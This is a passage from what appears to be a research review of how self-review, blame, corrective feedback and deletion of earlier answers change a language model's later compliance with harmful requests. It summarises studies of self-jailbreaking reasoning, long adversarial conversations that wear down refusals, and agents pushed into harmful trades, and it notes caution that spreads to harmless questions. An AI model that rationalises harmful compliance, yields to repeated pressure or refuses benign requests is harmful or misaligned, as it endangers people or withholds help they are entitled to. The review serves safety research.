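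This objection doesn't apply to the effect of step-by-step reasoning, which doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If the effect carried over to harmful requests, reflection would reduce harmful compliance when a critic pressed the model to be more careful and increase it when a user pressed the model to drop a refusal. The experiment only suggests this, because its models chose between two answers to ethics questions and had not produced harmful output beforehand.

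### Reviews that overturn right answers

The worry that reflection can unsettle refusals comes from older research on ordinary questions. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. People sometimes call the review prompts "are you sure?" prompts, although the wording was closer to a request to check the answer and report any errors. Accuracy fell after review in nearly every test.

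| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

In the first row, the review must have changed at least half of the right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options on this test were plausible enough for a model to switch to them when told to look for a problem. When they stopped the process as soon as an answer was correct, GPT-3.5's score rose to 89.7%, so the model could produce better answers but couldn't identify which ones to leave unchanged.

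Changing the wording of the review prompt didn't reliably solve this. With one version, Llama 2's mathematics score fell by only 4 points after one round, but its common-sense score fell by 40, more than with either of the other versions.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, separate the ability to keep right answers from the ability to fix wrong ones. The score after a review combines the two:

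P(right after) = P(right first) × P(kept, if right) + P(wrong first) × P(fixed, if wrong)

A review that fixes most harmful answers can still increase their total number if it also overturns refusals. In an invented example, a model receives 1,000 harmful requests, refuses 950 and complies with 50. A review that fixes 60% of the harmful answers removes 30 of them. If it also overturns 4% of the refusals, it adds 38, and the total rises from 50 to 58. Better safety training increases this risk because it leaves more refusals to overturn and fewer harmful answers to fix. A system that reviews only answers already flagged as harmful, as in Kim and Cho's experiments, avoids the problem.

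Later research has found both failures and successes. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (2024) reports that prompting models to review their answers made those answers waver, even on simple factual questions. The models tested included OpenAI's o1. Repeating the question after the review prompt helped, as did fine-tuning on a few examples. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) found that self-correction can work if the prompt is neutral and the model always picks its most probable next word.

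*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) linked the effect of reflection to how many of a model's candidate answers were already right. On questions of medium difficulty, reflection helped when most of the candidate answers were wrong and often hurt when half or more were right. On hard questions, it hurt only when all of them were right.

None of these experiments involves harmful requests. Together they suggest that a model that is usually right should not review every answer, and that any safety test of reflection should report how often refusals turn into compliance separately from how often harmful answers are corrected.

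### The same mistake on the second attempt

Reflection can also raise a score without fixing the original fault. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models for new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychology test made of trick questions. In a famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. A valid new item needs a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and must not copy an existing item.

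When an item failed, the model had to explain the failure, write itself advice, and try again with that advice in its prompt. The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%, but of the 567 attempts that failed again, 484 (85%) failed in the same way as before.

That figure overstates the problem. It excludes the attempts that succeeded, and when those are included, about 60% of all attempts repeated the original failure. A few kinds of failure were also very common, so the researchers estimate that 75% of the second failures would have matched the first by chance, about 11 percentage points less than the share that did.

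There is also no sign that the reflection caused the repetition. When models replaced the failed items without using any advice, 89% of their second failures matched the first, compared with 84–85% for the three kinds of advice. Replacing items this way also raised scores about as much as two of the three kinds of advice did, so much of the improvement probably came from having another try.

One case comes closer to the idea that reflection gives a model bad reasons. OpenAI's o4-mini proposed a riddle about lily pads that is one of the test's best-known items, but wrote that it was widely shared and not part of the test. On the second attempt, the model justified the riddle again and resubmitted it. Copying from the context may contribute to such repetition, as it did for Gumaan's small agents. When exact repeats were banned, those agents resubmitted the failed command with bits of the error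 message attached.

Writing trick questions is harmless, so this study is further from harmful compliance than the others. It is relevant because the models failed, reflected on the failure and then tried again, which did not happen in the self-jailbreaking and nudge experiments. A comparable study of harm would have to test whether a model that has criticised its wifi answer makes the same excuse for the flatmate request.

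### Reflection directed at safety

Defenders of reflection can reply that these failures come from particular kinds of training and prompts. The models in the self-jailbreaking study had learned to solve problems, so their reasoning focused on how to fulfil the request. Prompting a model to judge whether an answer is harmful gives it a different task and usually reduces harm, as in the self-checks of Phan and colleagues.

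Yan and colleagues provide some of the best support for this reply, although their main result points the other way. They identified several lazy habits in the models' reasoning, such as looking for confirmation of a first idea without checking it. They then fine-tuned eight models on mathematics solutions that GPT-4o-mini had edited either to include these habits or to remove them. The two sets were similar in length. All eight models gave more harmful answers after training on the lazy solutions, while five gave fewer after training on the careful ones. The quality of a model's reasoning therefore seems to matter more than the amount. However, Mixtral-8x7B became 29 points more harmful even after training on the careful solutions.

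Training can also teach a model to correct its own justifications for harmful compliance. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* keeps a model's flawed reasoning in the training example and adds a self-check that identifies the mistake before the answer. As in STAR-S, the model learns to write only the correction. For Qwen3-32B, this cut the average harm score on five safety tests from 39.8 to 9.9, while its average score on mathematics, science and programming fell only from 85.8 to 83.6. Rewriting the reasoning to remove the justification did slightly better on both, with averages of 6.1 and 84.9, so reflecting on the mistake helped but had no advantage over training on an example without it.

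*Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) reports that, in models that handle both images and text, a trained reflection stage guided by an explicit safety policy raised the share of safe responses to one attack from below 40% to over 90%. This is evidence against the claim that reflection generally makes harm more likely. However, like most of the evidence for revising before delivery, it covers only the answer under review.

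How a model became unsafe also affects whether reflection helps. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) compares how models made unsafe by different methods respond when asked to reflect on safety before answering. Among models made unsafe with reinforcement learning, reflection lowered the average harm score from the maximum of 5.00 to 1.00 for Qwen and to 2.70 for Llama. It reduced harm much less in models made unsafe with supervised fine-tuning. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning had left the models' awareness of safety violations intact, so the reflection prompt could draw on it.

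The self-jailbreaking models could also recognise harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them directly whether the requests were safe, they answered correctly 95–99% of the time, yet they complied with most of the same requests when they weren't asked to judge safety. A prompt that makes a model judge the harm may therefore have the opposite effect from one that asks it to explain itself. For example, asking "what was harmful about that?" after the wifi answer encourages the model to use what it knows about harm, while asking "why did you say that?" encourages it to defend its answer.

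## The view that a model should be given the right answer without blame

A user can correct the wifi answer by saying that the neighbour's permission comes first, without asking the model for a critique. The argument for correcting a model this way has four steps.

1. A right answer tells the model what to do, while a verdict such as "that was wrong" only tells it what to avoid.
2. Blame adds text to the context that casts the model as a wrongdoer.
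3. Models tend to continue in the character that their context describes.
4. Blame may therefore lead to further harm that the correction alone would not.

Experiments support the first step for reasoning and planning tasks, but not yet for harmful requests. The second step is true almost by definition, and the third has only indirect support. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests the conclusion by giving models the same correction with varying blame and measuring their harmful behaviour afterwards.

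### What a verdict leaves open

On a question with four options, telling a model that B is wrong leaves three possible answers, while telling it that C is right leaves one. On an open-ended question, telling it that its answer is wrong still leaves countless others.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, compared verdicts with fuller guidance on nine sets of questions covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. Whenever a model answered wrongly, it received feedback and tried again, up to ten times, with its earlier attempts still in the prompt. The feedback took one of three forms:

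- a bare statement that the answer was wrong;
- an analysis of the error by the same model, which could now see the right answer and, for some tasks, a worked solution;
- an analysis by GPT-4.1 mini, which had the same information.

Three Llama models received all three kinds of feedback. The table shows how much higher they scored after ten rounds with GPT-4.1 mini's analysis than with the verdict alone.

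| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Difficult science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +26.7 points | +6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | +33.3 points | +13.1 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +26.7 points, to 73.3% | +10.6 points, to 96.5% |

The mathematics set has only 30 problems, so a difference of 26.7 points is eight problems. Guidance clearly helped more than a bare verdict, but the experiment didn't test giving the right answer on its own. The researchers masked the final answer in the feedback, so the models got an explanation without it. The models also got feedback only after a mistake, so every version told them that they had failed.

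Even with the best feedback, however, the paper's Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached if they had used all of it. Even the best models stayed 15–25% below this ceiling on the competition problems and 3–8% below it on the science questions. No model got above 20% on multiplication with altered rules. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

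Jiang and colleagues then had another model, o4-mini, sort the errors that the Claude models still made on four of the tasks. In 63–100% of cases, depending on the task and model, the feedback had been clear and accurate but the model hadn't used it properly. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two wrong options. The researchers found no explanation in the models' confidence, their familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps.

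So a model may fail to use a correction even when the correction is nearly complete and free of blame. But these tasks test reasoning, and a model can read good advice about a multiplication and still get it wrong. Declining to help with spying takes no calculation, so resistance to feedback could be weaker for harmful requests, or it could have different causes.

Newer results are also more favourable. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised answers containing deliberately introduced faults. The larger model fixed 95.6% of them with feedback and 86.3% without, while the smaller one fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without. On more natural examples, feedback raised the larger model's rate from 70% to 89% and the smaller one's from 26% to 53%. These figures measure how often the models repaired the same answer, not how they behaved later.

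Feedback helps much less when it contains no new information. *COMPASS* (2025), which tests agents on finding the best option within a user's constraints, includes suspicious users who tell the agent to double-check its work but give no further information. This didn't significantly help any of the models. Similarly, agents that had damaged something seldom repaired it when told where the error was, but did better when given a repair plan.

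Gumaan's work with very small models found no clear benefit from supplying the correction. He expanded an error message to name the argument the model should have used, which is about as close to the right answer as such a message can get. The log-probability of repeating the failed command changed by −0.20 (95% interval −0.48 to +0.08). This means the repeat became about 18% less likely, but the interval ranges from a 38% reduction to an 8% increase.

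Gumaan also tried an instruction not to repeat failed calls, without telling the model what to do instead. In a test of 24 tasks, the instruction had no clear effect on how often a model with half a billion parameters repeated failed calls, but the model completed 58% of the tasks instead of 42%. Gumaan doesn't claim to know why. The instruction may have made the model more careful in general.

A verdict may also be more informative about harm than about arithmetic. A model learns almost nothing about the product of two five-digit numbers from being told "wrong", but after the wifi answer it can infer fairly clearly that it should have refused. It can't infer what harmless help it could have given, such as suggesting that the user ask for a guest password. A model that receives only verdicts might therefore learn to refuse many innocent requests along with the flatmate one, while a model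 given the right answer can learn which help is acceptable. This is a reason to expect that supplying the right answer works better, but nobody has measured whether it does.

### Which character the model continues

The argument about character depends on how language models learn to write. Their training text includes many conversations in which one person accuses another, and the accused person's reply tends to fit their character. If a conversation establishes that the assistant is careless or malicious, the most likely continuation may be more careless or malicious behaviour.

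The difficulty with this view is that blame doesn't determine which character a model will adopt next. In human writing, some people who are told off become defensive, while others apologise and behave better. An early experiment at Facebook AI Research shows how much a model's response to blame depends on training.

*SaFeRDialogues* (Ung, Xu and Boureau, 2021) examined how the chatbots of the time responded when someone objected to an offensive remark. They often attacked the critic or ignored the objection. When one bot was told that there was no need to attack someone for thinking differently, it denied attacking anyone and called the other person a loser. The researchers attribute such replies to defensive human conversations in the training data, much of which came from Reddit.

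An automatic classifier judged 98.1% of this bot's replies safe in ordinary conversation but only 76.0% safe after an objection. The objection always followed an offensive remark, which was also in the context, and there was no comparison in which the remark went unchallenged, so the remark rather than the criticism may have caused the drop.

The researchers then collected 7,881 conversations in which someone objects to an offensive remark and the speaker accepts the criticism graciously. After they fine-tuned the bot on these conversations and ordinary chat, it apologised in about 90% of cases, up from 19%, and the classifier labelled every reply safe. The bot now responded to the same kind of objections contritely instead of defensively. Today's assistants have had far more training in courtesy than the bots of 2021, so blame might push them towards apology more than towards further harm.

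One version of a model trained to take criticism well said "sorry" in 25% of its replies in ordinary conversation, and only 40% of those replies suited the context. Ung and colleagues traced this to their training data. The ordinary conversations came with short descriptions of the speakers, while the ones containing criticism did not, so a missing description became a cue to apologise. Removing the descriptions brought the rate down to 6%, compared with 5% for the original bot.

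Even then, the bot sometimes took criticism of something else as criticism of itself. In one conversation about the history of voting rights, the bot mentioned that women in the past couldn't vote, and the user exclaimed that this was sexist. The bot apologised, thanked the user for pointing it out, and promised to reflect. But the model was not updated after the conversation, and Ung and colleagues warn that it would keep making the mistake it had promised to reflect on.

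Evidence from recent models is indirect. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail by training Claude on documents about its constitution and stories of AIs that behave admirably, which suggests that descriptions of a character can affect a model's behaviour. But those descriptions were flattering and the model was trained on them, so the result doesn't establish whether an unflattering sentence in the model's context would make its behaviour worse.

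### Experiments that vary blame or attribution

Six studies resemble the missing experiment in that each varies something related to blame: a threat of blame, a false accusation, the apparent author of an error, the user's manners, the user's mood, or the agent's legal liability. None does this while giving the model the same correction of a harmful answer each time.

*A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) gives the most direct support for the worry about blame. Another bank asks a trading agent to make trades that would cause clients losses by triggering their stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls far enough. The trading instructions stay the same while the other bank's wording varies. The agent traded in the requested direction 3 times out of 60 with neutral wording and 20 times out of 60 with wording about blame, and the clients' simulated losses rose from $0.76 million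 to $2.81 million.

The study also used wording about losses, gains and credit, which makes it possible to separate two influences.

| Wording of the request | Nobody named as responsible | Someone responsible for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| About a good outcome | 10% (gain) | 18% (credit) |
| About a bad outcome | 25% (loss) | 33% (blame) |

Moving down the table adds 15 percentage points on average, and moving across it adds 8.3. The second difference has a standard error of 4.7 points, so it could easily be zero. Most of the effect of blame therefore seems to come from the prospect of a bad outcome, which the wording about losses also conveys. The blame was part of the new request and added pressure to agree to it, whereas a user who blames a model for giving harmful help is discouraging such help.

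*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines agents that are falsely accused of a mistake after doing their work correctly. In one condition, the concern is listed neutrally as an unresolved item. In another, a project file describes the agent as prone to the alleged mistake, for example as tending to make access permissions too tight. This is very close to the kind of blame the argument has in mind, because it places a description of the agent's character in its context. But the accusation is false, so an agent does damage by accepting it, whereas accepting criticism would be the right response after a real harmful answer.

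The clearest evidence that attribution matters comes from arithmetic and logic. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right result. The blind spot is

1 − P(correct | error in the model's own text) / P(correct | same error in the user's text)

Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the recovery rate was on average 64.5% lower for a model's own errors than for identical errors made by the user. With a drop of that size, a model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors would recover from only about 28% of its own.

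The result shows that a model may handle the same mistake differently when the text presents it as the model's own. It doesn't show that blame does harm, because no one blames the model in either condition. This suggests that a critic could correct a model without blame by showing it the bad answer as somebody else's text, much as Kim and Cho presented the old request and answer as data. Tsui notes that moving an error into the user's message also changes its position in the conversation, so he can't separate the effect of position from that of attribution.

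Simple rudeness is easier to study than blame. The simulated users in *COMPASS* use nine communication styles, including rude, polite, formal and casual. Performance varied with the style, and GPT-5 was the most stable of the models. Rudeness about a planning task isn't blame for harm, but because tone can affect performance, a test of blame has to control for it.

### Evidence that disapproval helps

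In *ESC*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that a user's disappointment made a model behave better, which counts against the idea that negative feedback makes models behave worse. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that handles images and text, harmful requests about pictures. When a second model judged an answer inadequate, LLaVA tried again with an added sentence, such as one in which the user says they feel sad and disappointed. The second model then chose between the two answers.

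| What the model received before trying again | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| No second attempt | 71.6% |
| No added sentence | 69.1% |
| Neutral request to review and revise | 48.6% |
| Calm, positive emotion | 49.5% |
| Excited, positive emotion | 43.5% |
| Angry or similarly agitated emotion | 34.8% |
| Sad or disappointed emotion | 31.2% |

None of these sentences contains the right answer. Expressing sadness reduced harm by 17 points more than politely asking for a revision did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that negative feedback generally backfires. The sentences were also shorter than the neutral requests, so length doesn't explain the difference.

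There are still reasons to be cautious about applying this to blame. The sentences describe the user's feelings and don't accuse the model of anything. In the procedure Nguyen and colleagues describe, the second prompt contains the picture, the question and the emotional sentence, but not the first answer. The model therefore isn't responding to criticism of something it can read, and a neutral request to review its previous answer may have had nothing to refer to.

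The same emotions also reduced harmful compliance on the first attempt, before the model had done anything wrong. Adding a sad sentence to the original request lowered the rate from 71.6% to 35.1%, and adding a calm one lowered it to 53.0%. Sad wording seems to make these models more cautious in general, rather than teaching them about a mistake. The full method also helped two newer models, though they had less room to improve. Their rates fell from 8.4% to 3.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 10.5% to 6.5% for InternVL3-8B.

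Telling an agent that it is responsible for its actions can also reduce misconduct. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), agents with an explicit goal behaved in misaligned ways in 70.3% of cases. Stating that the agent itself would be liable lowered this to 57.6%, and agents took more risks when the consequences fell on others. The liability statement came before the agent acted, so it was a warning rather than a reproach, but it still implied that the agent could be at fault.

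Condemning a request is also different from condemning the model. In the Barcelona audit, a legal warning made all six systems refuse almost everything. The warning strongly condemned the kind of text the user was about to ask for, but it did not accuse the model of anything.

The distinction between moral clarity and blame also applies to a model's own refusals. A model asked to help someone secretly read a flatmate's texts could explain that this violates her privacy and could frighten her. That leaves a stronger statement against spying in the context than "Sorry, I can't help with that", and might make the model less likely to give in later. If explicit rebuttals do work better than polite refusals, that supports moral clarity rather than blame, because a rebuttal condemns the request and portrays the model as objecting to it. If the argument about character is right, that portrayal should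 help prevent later harmful behaviour.

### Anthropic's position on mistakes

Anthropic has adopted part of the case against blame as policy. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to care about the consequences of its actions, take ownership of its mistakes, and try to learn from them as an ethically mature adult would, but says this maturity doesn't require "excessive anxiety, self-flagellation, perfectionism, or scrupulosity".

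Anthropic's stated reason concerns Claude's conduct as well as its welfare. Anthropic writes that people who are anxious about failing often behave worse than people who are self-assured, because "fear distorts judgment and can crowd out authentic engagement". A model that absorbed human anxieties about failure might make worse choices in the same way. Anthropic would prefer Claude to be settled enough to ask what a user intends, admit uncertainty, or push back.

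The passage also comes close to the argument about character. Anthropic expects that some of Claude's conduct won't match the constitution, and hopes Claude will keep its commitment to safety and ethics when it sees evidence of its own flaws, rather than conclude that the commitment is "flimsy or unreal". A model that has just helped with the wifi hacking would then treat its answer as a lapse rather than a sign of what kind of assistant it is.

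The web version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* gives a more general reason for concern about self-image. Anthropic currently believes that training Claude to behave in even a narrow way often has broad effects on Claude's understanding of who it is. For example, a rule to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation could teach Claude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Similarly, a model trained on many reproaches might learn that it is the kind of assistant that deserves them. This last inference is not Anthropic's, and it applies to training, not to a reproach in a chat.

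The passage on mistakes gives reasons for a design choice. Its analogy with anxious people is plausible, but it reports no experimental comparison of models that were blamed with models that were not. The results with sad and disappointed users even suggest that blame may help, at least for small models and single answers. The constitution also doesn't recommend silence about fault. Under it, models should own their mistakes, which they can hardly do if nobody, including the model, names them.

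### The case for naming the fault

A model may learn too little from the right answer alone. "Ask your neighbour for a guest password" solves the wifi problem, but nothing in it applies to the flatmate's phone. "That answer was wrong because it helped someone get into another person's network without consent" gives a principle that covers both. In the work on Claude's ethical training, examples that explained good conduct reduced misconduct more than examples that only showed it, which supports giving reasons.

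Some training methods keep the criticism for a related purpose. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* contrasts early work, which trained only on the improved answer as Constitutional AI does, with a later method called ALT, which kept the feedback in the training context. In outline, such a method raises

log P(improved answer | request, critique; weights)

so that the model learns how a particular criticism leads to a particular correction. This is a good way to make a model responsive to criticism. It doesn't by itself make the model avoid the fault when no one has criticised it, because the critique is part of the condition under which the model learned to answer well.

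Naming the fault also makes it clear in the conversation that the earlier advice was wrong. If the user only adds a remark about guest passwords, nothing withdraws the first piece of advice, and the model might treat the two as alternatives. Another person reading the conversation might still look for VeryEasyHack, and a developer searching the logs for failures would find no sign that anyone had noticed one. When the model corrects itself, leaving out the error could mislead the user, who could reasonably assume that the earlier advice still stood.

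Most of these benefits come from the verdict and the reason, and a critic can supply both without describing the model. For example, a critic could withdraw the bad advice, state the principle and give the right answer by writing, "The earlier answer was wrong, because nobody should enter someone else's network without permission. Ask your neighbour for a guest password." Adding "you are an irresponsible assistant" would only give the model a description of itself to apply to the flatmate request.

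## Whether the harmful answer does damage by staying in the conversation

A critique, revision or apology added after the wifi answer leaves the recommendation of VeryEasyHack in the context. If that recommendation makes the model more likely to cause further harm, a few sentences of criticism may be too weak to offset the effect, and deleting or replacing the answer should work better. If the effect is slight, deletion helps little and removes a record that might have made the model more careful.

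The dispute is therefore about how much a harmful answer left in the conversation increases later harmful behaviour, and how much of that effect a critique or revision can undo. Researchers have measured both, but seldom in the same experiment, and mostly with mistakes other than complying with harmful requests.

### When nobody comments

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) examined what a model does after an unsafe answer when nobody corrects it. At Sapienza University in Rome, 48 master's students had two hours to make Minerva-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, misbehave. The researchers analysed 597 of the conversations, using the classifier Llama Guard to label each message as safe or unsafe. They counted a recovery when a safe answer followed an unsafe one.

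Llama Guard flagged an unsafe answer from Minerva in 202 conversations (33.8%). In 87 of them (14.6% of all conversations and 43% of those with an unsafe answer), Minerva went back to giving safe answers at least once. In those conversations it typically gave unsafe answers for about two turns and then safe ones for three or four. In 19 conversations it recovered, failed again and recovered again.

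These figures are a poor measure of how much a harmful answer raises the chance of further harmful answers. Students usually moved on once an attack had worked, so many conversations ended before the model could recover. A safe answer to a harmless message also counted as a recovery, and some runs of safe answers ended only because the conversation did.

The labels are also unreliable. Llama Guard agreed with human annotators on 77% of conversations, but mostly on safe ones. Of the conversations that either Llama Guard or the annotators labelled unsafe, they agreed on only about 35%. They disagreed partly because the annotators judged whether the attack as a whole had succeeded, while Llama Guard classified each answer. A larger version of Llama Guard agreed with the annotators less often (70%) and found fewer recoveries, which lasted 2.3 turns on average. Sorokoletova and colleagues call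 their results preliminary.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, followed models for much longer. They gave one copy of a model a harmful goal and had it keep pressing a second copy, even after the second copy had complied. The goal was to get either medical advice that should come from a professional or information about building weapons. Llama Guard again judged the answers.

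| Model and goal | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Harsher requests don't seem to explain the decline. As the conversations went on, Llama Guard rated more of the attacker's messages as safe, yet the model's replies kept getting worse. This is consistent with earlier concessions making later ones easier. But a mild message like "and the next step?" can pursue the same harmful goal, and by the 51st reply the context also contains fifty rounds of the attacker's insistence. Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length or the model's own answers caused the decline.

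The length of a conversation alone doesn't necessarily make a model less safe. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models playing assigned characters refused more unsafe requests as their conversations continued. In one type of conversation, they also refused more harmless requests.

### Changing only the earlier answer

To isolate the effect of an earlier answer, an experimenter has to keep the request fixed and change what the model appears to have said before. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Request, Different Boundary*. They took 50 real questions from a computer security forum, all ambiguous because they concerned techniques that both defenders and attackers use, and sent them to eight recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In some conversations, the same question had already appeared twice, with answers written by the researchers in which the model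 agreed to help both times or refused both times.

| Earlier answers | Model gave full help |
|---|---|
| Two refusals | 57.8% |
| None | 75.3% |
| Two agreements | 81.0% |

The agreements raised compliance by about 6 percentage points, and the refusals lowered it by 17.5. Some of this difference arose because compliance had less room to rise than to fall, and the 6-point effect varied between evaluations. If harmful answers have the same effect as the agreements, deleting one would lower compliance by about 6 points, and replacing it with a refusal would lower it by about 23. The refusals hardly affected clearly harmless questions, which the models still answered 397 times out of 400.

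A smaller test is closer to the flatmate request because the earlier agreement concerned an unrelated task. On 20 questions, the models gave full help in 42% of cases after refusals, 68% after agreeing to something unrelated, and 77% after agreeing to the same question. Some of the effect of agreeing therefore seems to carry over between topics. But the baseline is earlier refusals, so the test doesn't show how much an unrelated agreement would increase full help compared with a conversation that had no earlier answers.

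A revealing history can also make a model more cautious. When Yang and colleagues preceded a request with an explanation, a feasibility check and a limited demonstration, the share of answers giving full help fell from 74.2% to 57.2% on a mixed set of 75 questions. Over half of the new refusals mentioned the earlier dialogue, compared with about 5% of the answers that still gave full help. Deleting such a history would remove the evidence that made the models more cautious. The models also became less helpful with harmless questions, so some of the added caution was misplaced.

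Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether bad answers on one subject lead to bad answers on others. They put eight pieces of reckless financial advice into the context of Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked it 64 questions, many of them unrelated to money. When the advice appeared as a log of an assistant's replies, 3.9% of the new answers were misaligned, meaning a judge model scored them as clearly contrary to human values. When the prompt also told Gemini to continue in the same style, the rate rose to 52.3%. When the same advice appeared as documents, the rate was 0% without that instruction and 68.0% with it.

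Harmful text in the context was therefore not enough by itself to cause misaligned answers, at least for this model. Gemini did follow the bad advice without an explicit instruction when the prompt was a series of worked examples with a blank for the next answer. Its misalignment rate was about 30 percentage points higher with this format than when the text was presented as documents. Several other recent models showed no such gap between the two formats.

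An ordinary chat is somewhere between a log and a set of worked examples. The user who asks about the flatmate's phone doesn't tell the model to keep answering as it did before, but a second request for help with snooping might imply that it should.

### Why small models repeat a failed command

The strongest evidence that a failed output makes a model more likely to repeat it comes from the very small agents in Gumaan's experiments. He measures two changes in the log-probability of writing a failed command again. The copying effect is the change from having the command in the context, and the message effect is the further change from marking it as a failure. The corrective gain is the sum of the two with the sign reversed, so a negative gain means that the command and its failure message together made the model more likely to repeat the command.

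He tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and all six had a negative gain. For the largest, the copying effect was 11.67 and the message effect 2.24, for a gain of −13.91 in natural logarithms. On average across the six models, each token of the failed command became about 2.8 times as probable. The failed command's share of the probability among four candidate commands rose from 6% to 54%.

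The correct command also became more likely, since it usually shares most of its wording with the failed one. But its likelihood rose much less, so the gap between them shifted in favour of the failed command.

For these commands, the error message slightly strengthened the tendency to repeat, perhaps because it mentioned the command's parts again. When three of the models repaired short programs, however, Python error messages pushed them slightly away from the code that had failed. For one of these models, the message effect was −0.67, but the copying effect was about a hundred times as large, at +71.02, so the model still became much more likely to write the faulty program again.

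This supports the worry about criticism, since even an accurate and specific message had less influence than the text it was about. It is unclear how far this applies to harmful compliance, because a reply about reading a flatmate's texts would share hardly any wording with a recommendation of VeryEasyHack. A request for a second hacking app would be a closer match.

The larger model in each family also copied less. Gumaan fitted a line to his results and found that the gain would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model moved that point to anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. He rejects the extrapolation himself, and the results don't justify assuming that a frontier model repeats its failures in this way.

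### Deleting the answer or replacing it

In Gumaan's test of a half-billion-parameter agent on 24 tasks, deleting the earlier output led to more repetition than any other option, even though deletion seems the obvious remedy if copying causes the damage.

| What the software did with a failed command | Failed commands that repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kept it with the error message | 31% | 42% |
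| Deleted it | 80% | 33% |
| Replaced it with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Kept it but blocked the exact wording | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failure restored the context that had produced it, and because the agent always chose the most probable next token, it wrote the same command again. Choosing tokens with some randomness would reduce this repetition. The description prevented it by changing the context without giving the agent the command to copy. With so few tasks, however, the description's advantage over keeping the command is uncertain. Neither the description nor the block helped the agent solve more tasks.

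The same is likely true of harmful requests. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, acknowledgement of the harm didn't carry over to new sessions. If the wifi answer were deleted and the same request sent again, the model would probably recommend VeryEasyHack again.

The flatmate request is different because it is new. Deleting the wifi answer would undo any effect it had on the response to that request, but can't fix the weakness that produced the wifi answer.

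*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) compared deletion with several kinds of verbal repair. The experiments concern false claims, not harmful requests. In one example, a model correctly answers that toads are frogs. The user insists, more and more firmly, that they are different species, and the model changes its answer to agree. The user then tells the model to ignore the earlier pressure and answer from factual knowledge, but the model repeats the wrong answer.

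Shnaidman measures the damage left after a repair as

remaining damage = P(wrong answer | conversation after repair) − P(wrong answer | no pressure)

He tested seven open models on two sets of 500 questions, which gives 14 combinations. He counted a combination as restored only if the model's accuracy, its confidence and this difference all returned almost to their levels without the pressure.

| Repair | Combinations restored, out of 14 |
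|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the pressure | 2 |
| User takes the claim back | 2 |
| System-level instruction to start afresh | 2 |
| Model has to verify the answer | 3 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| Reconstruction of the factual task replaces the conversation | 12 |
| Deletion of the pressure | 14 |

Deleting the pressure is almost guaranteed to score well because it leaves nearly the same context as the one used for comparison. Shnaidman treats that score as an upper limit. The neutral summary is more interesting because it usually works even though it keeps some of the history. It describes the exchange without arguing for the false claim and includes a statement that no user claim counts as verified evidence.

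The low scores for verbal repair also need careful interpretation, because the strict test counts both near-complete and small recoveries as failures. For Qwen2.5-14B on questions about common misconceptions, pressure raised the average probability of the wrong answer from 7.6% to 93.3%, and a request to ignore the pressure lowered it to 11.3%. This reversed about 96% of the increase but still missed the permitted margin. For Mistral-7B on harder questions, pressure raised the probability from 9.1% to 91.5%, and the same request lowered it only to 75.0%.

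Removing some of the pressure reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In five badly affected combinations, the remaining damage averaged 0.46 with the whole conversation, 0.41 without the most forceful message, 0.28 without the two most forceful, and almost zero with all the pressure removed. If harmful answers work in a similar way, deleting only the worst of several would leave much of their effect.

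We also can't tell whether the damage came from the user's insistence or the model's own wrong answers. The histories contain both, and Shnaidman says his experiments don't separate their effects. Mentioning the false answer without the user's pressure had a much smaller effect, which suggests that the insistence mattered. In the wifi conversation, the user asks once and the model complies immediately, so there is little insistence to remove.

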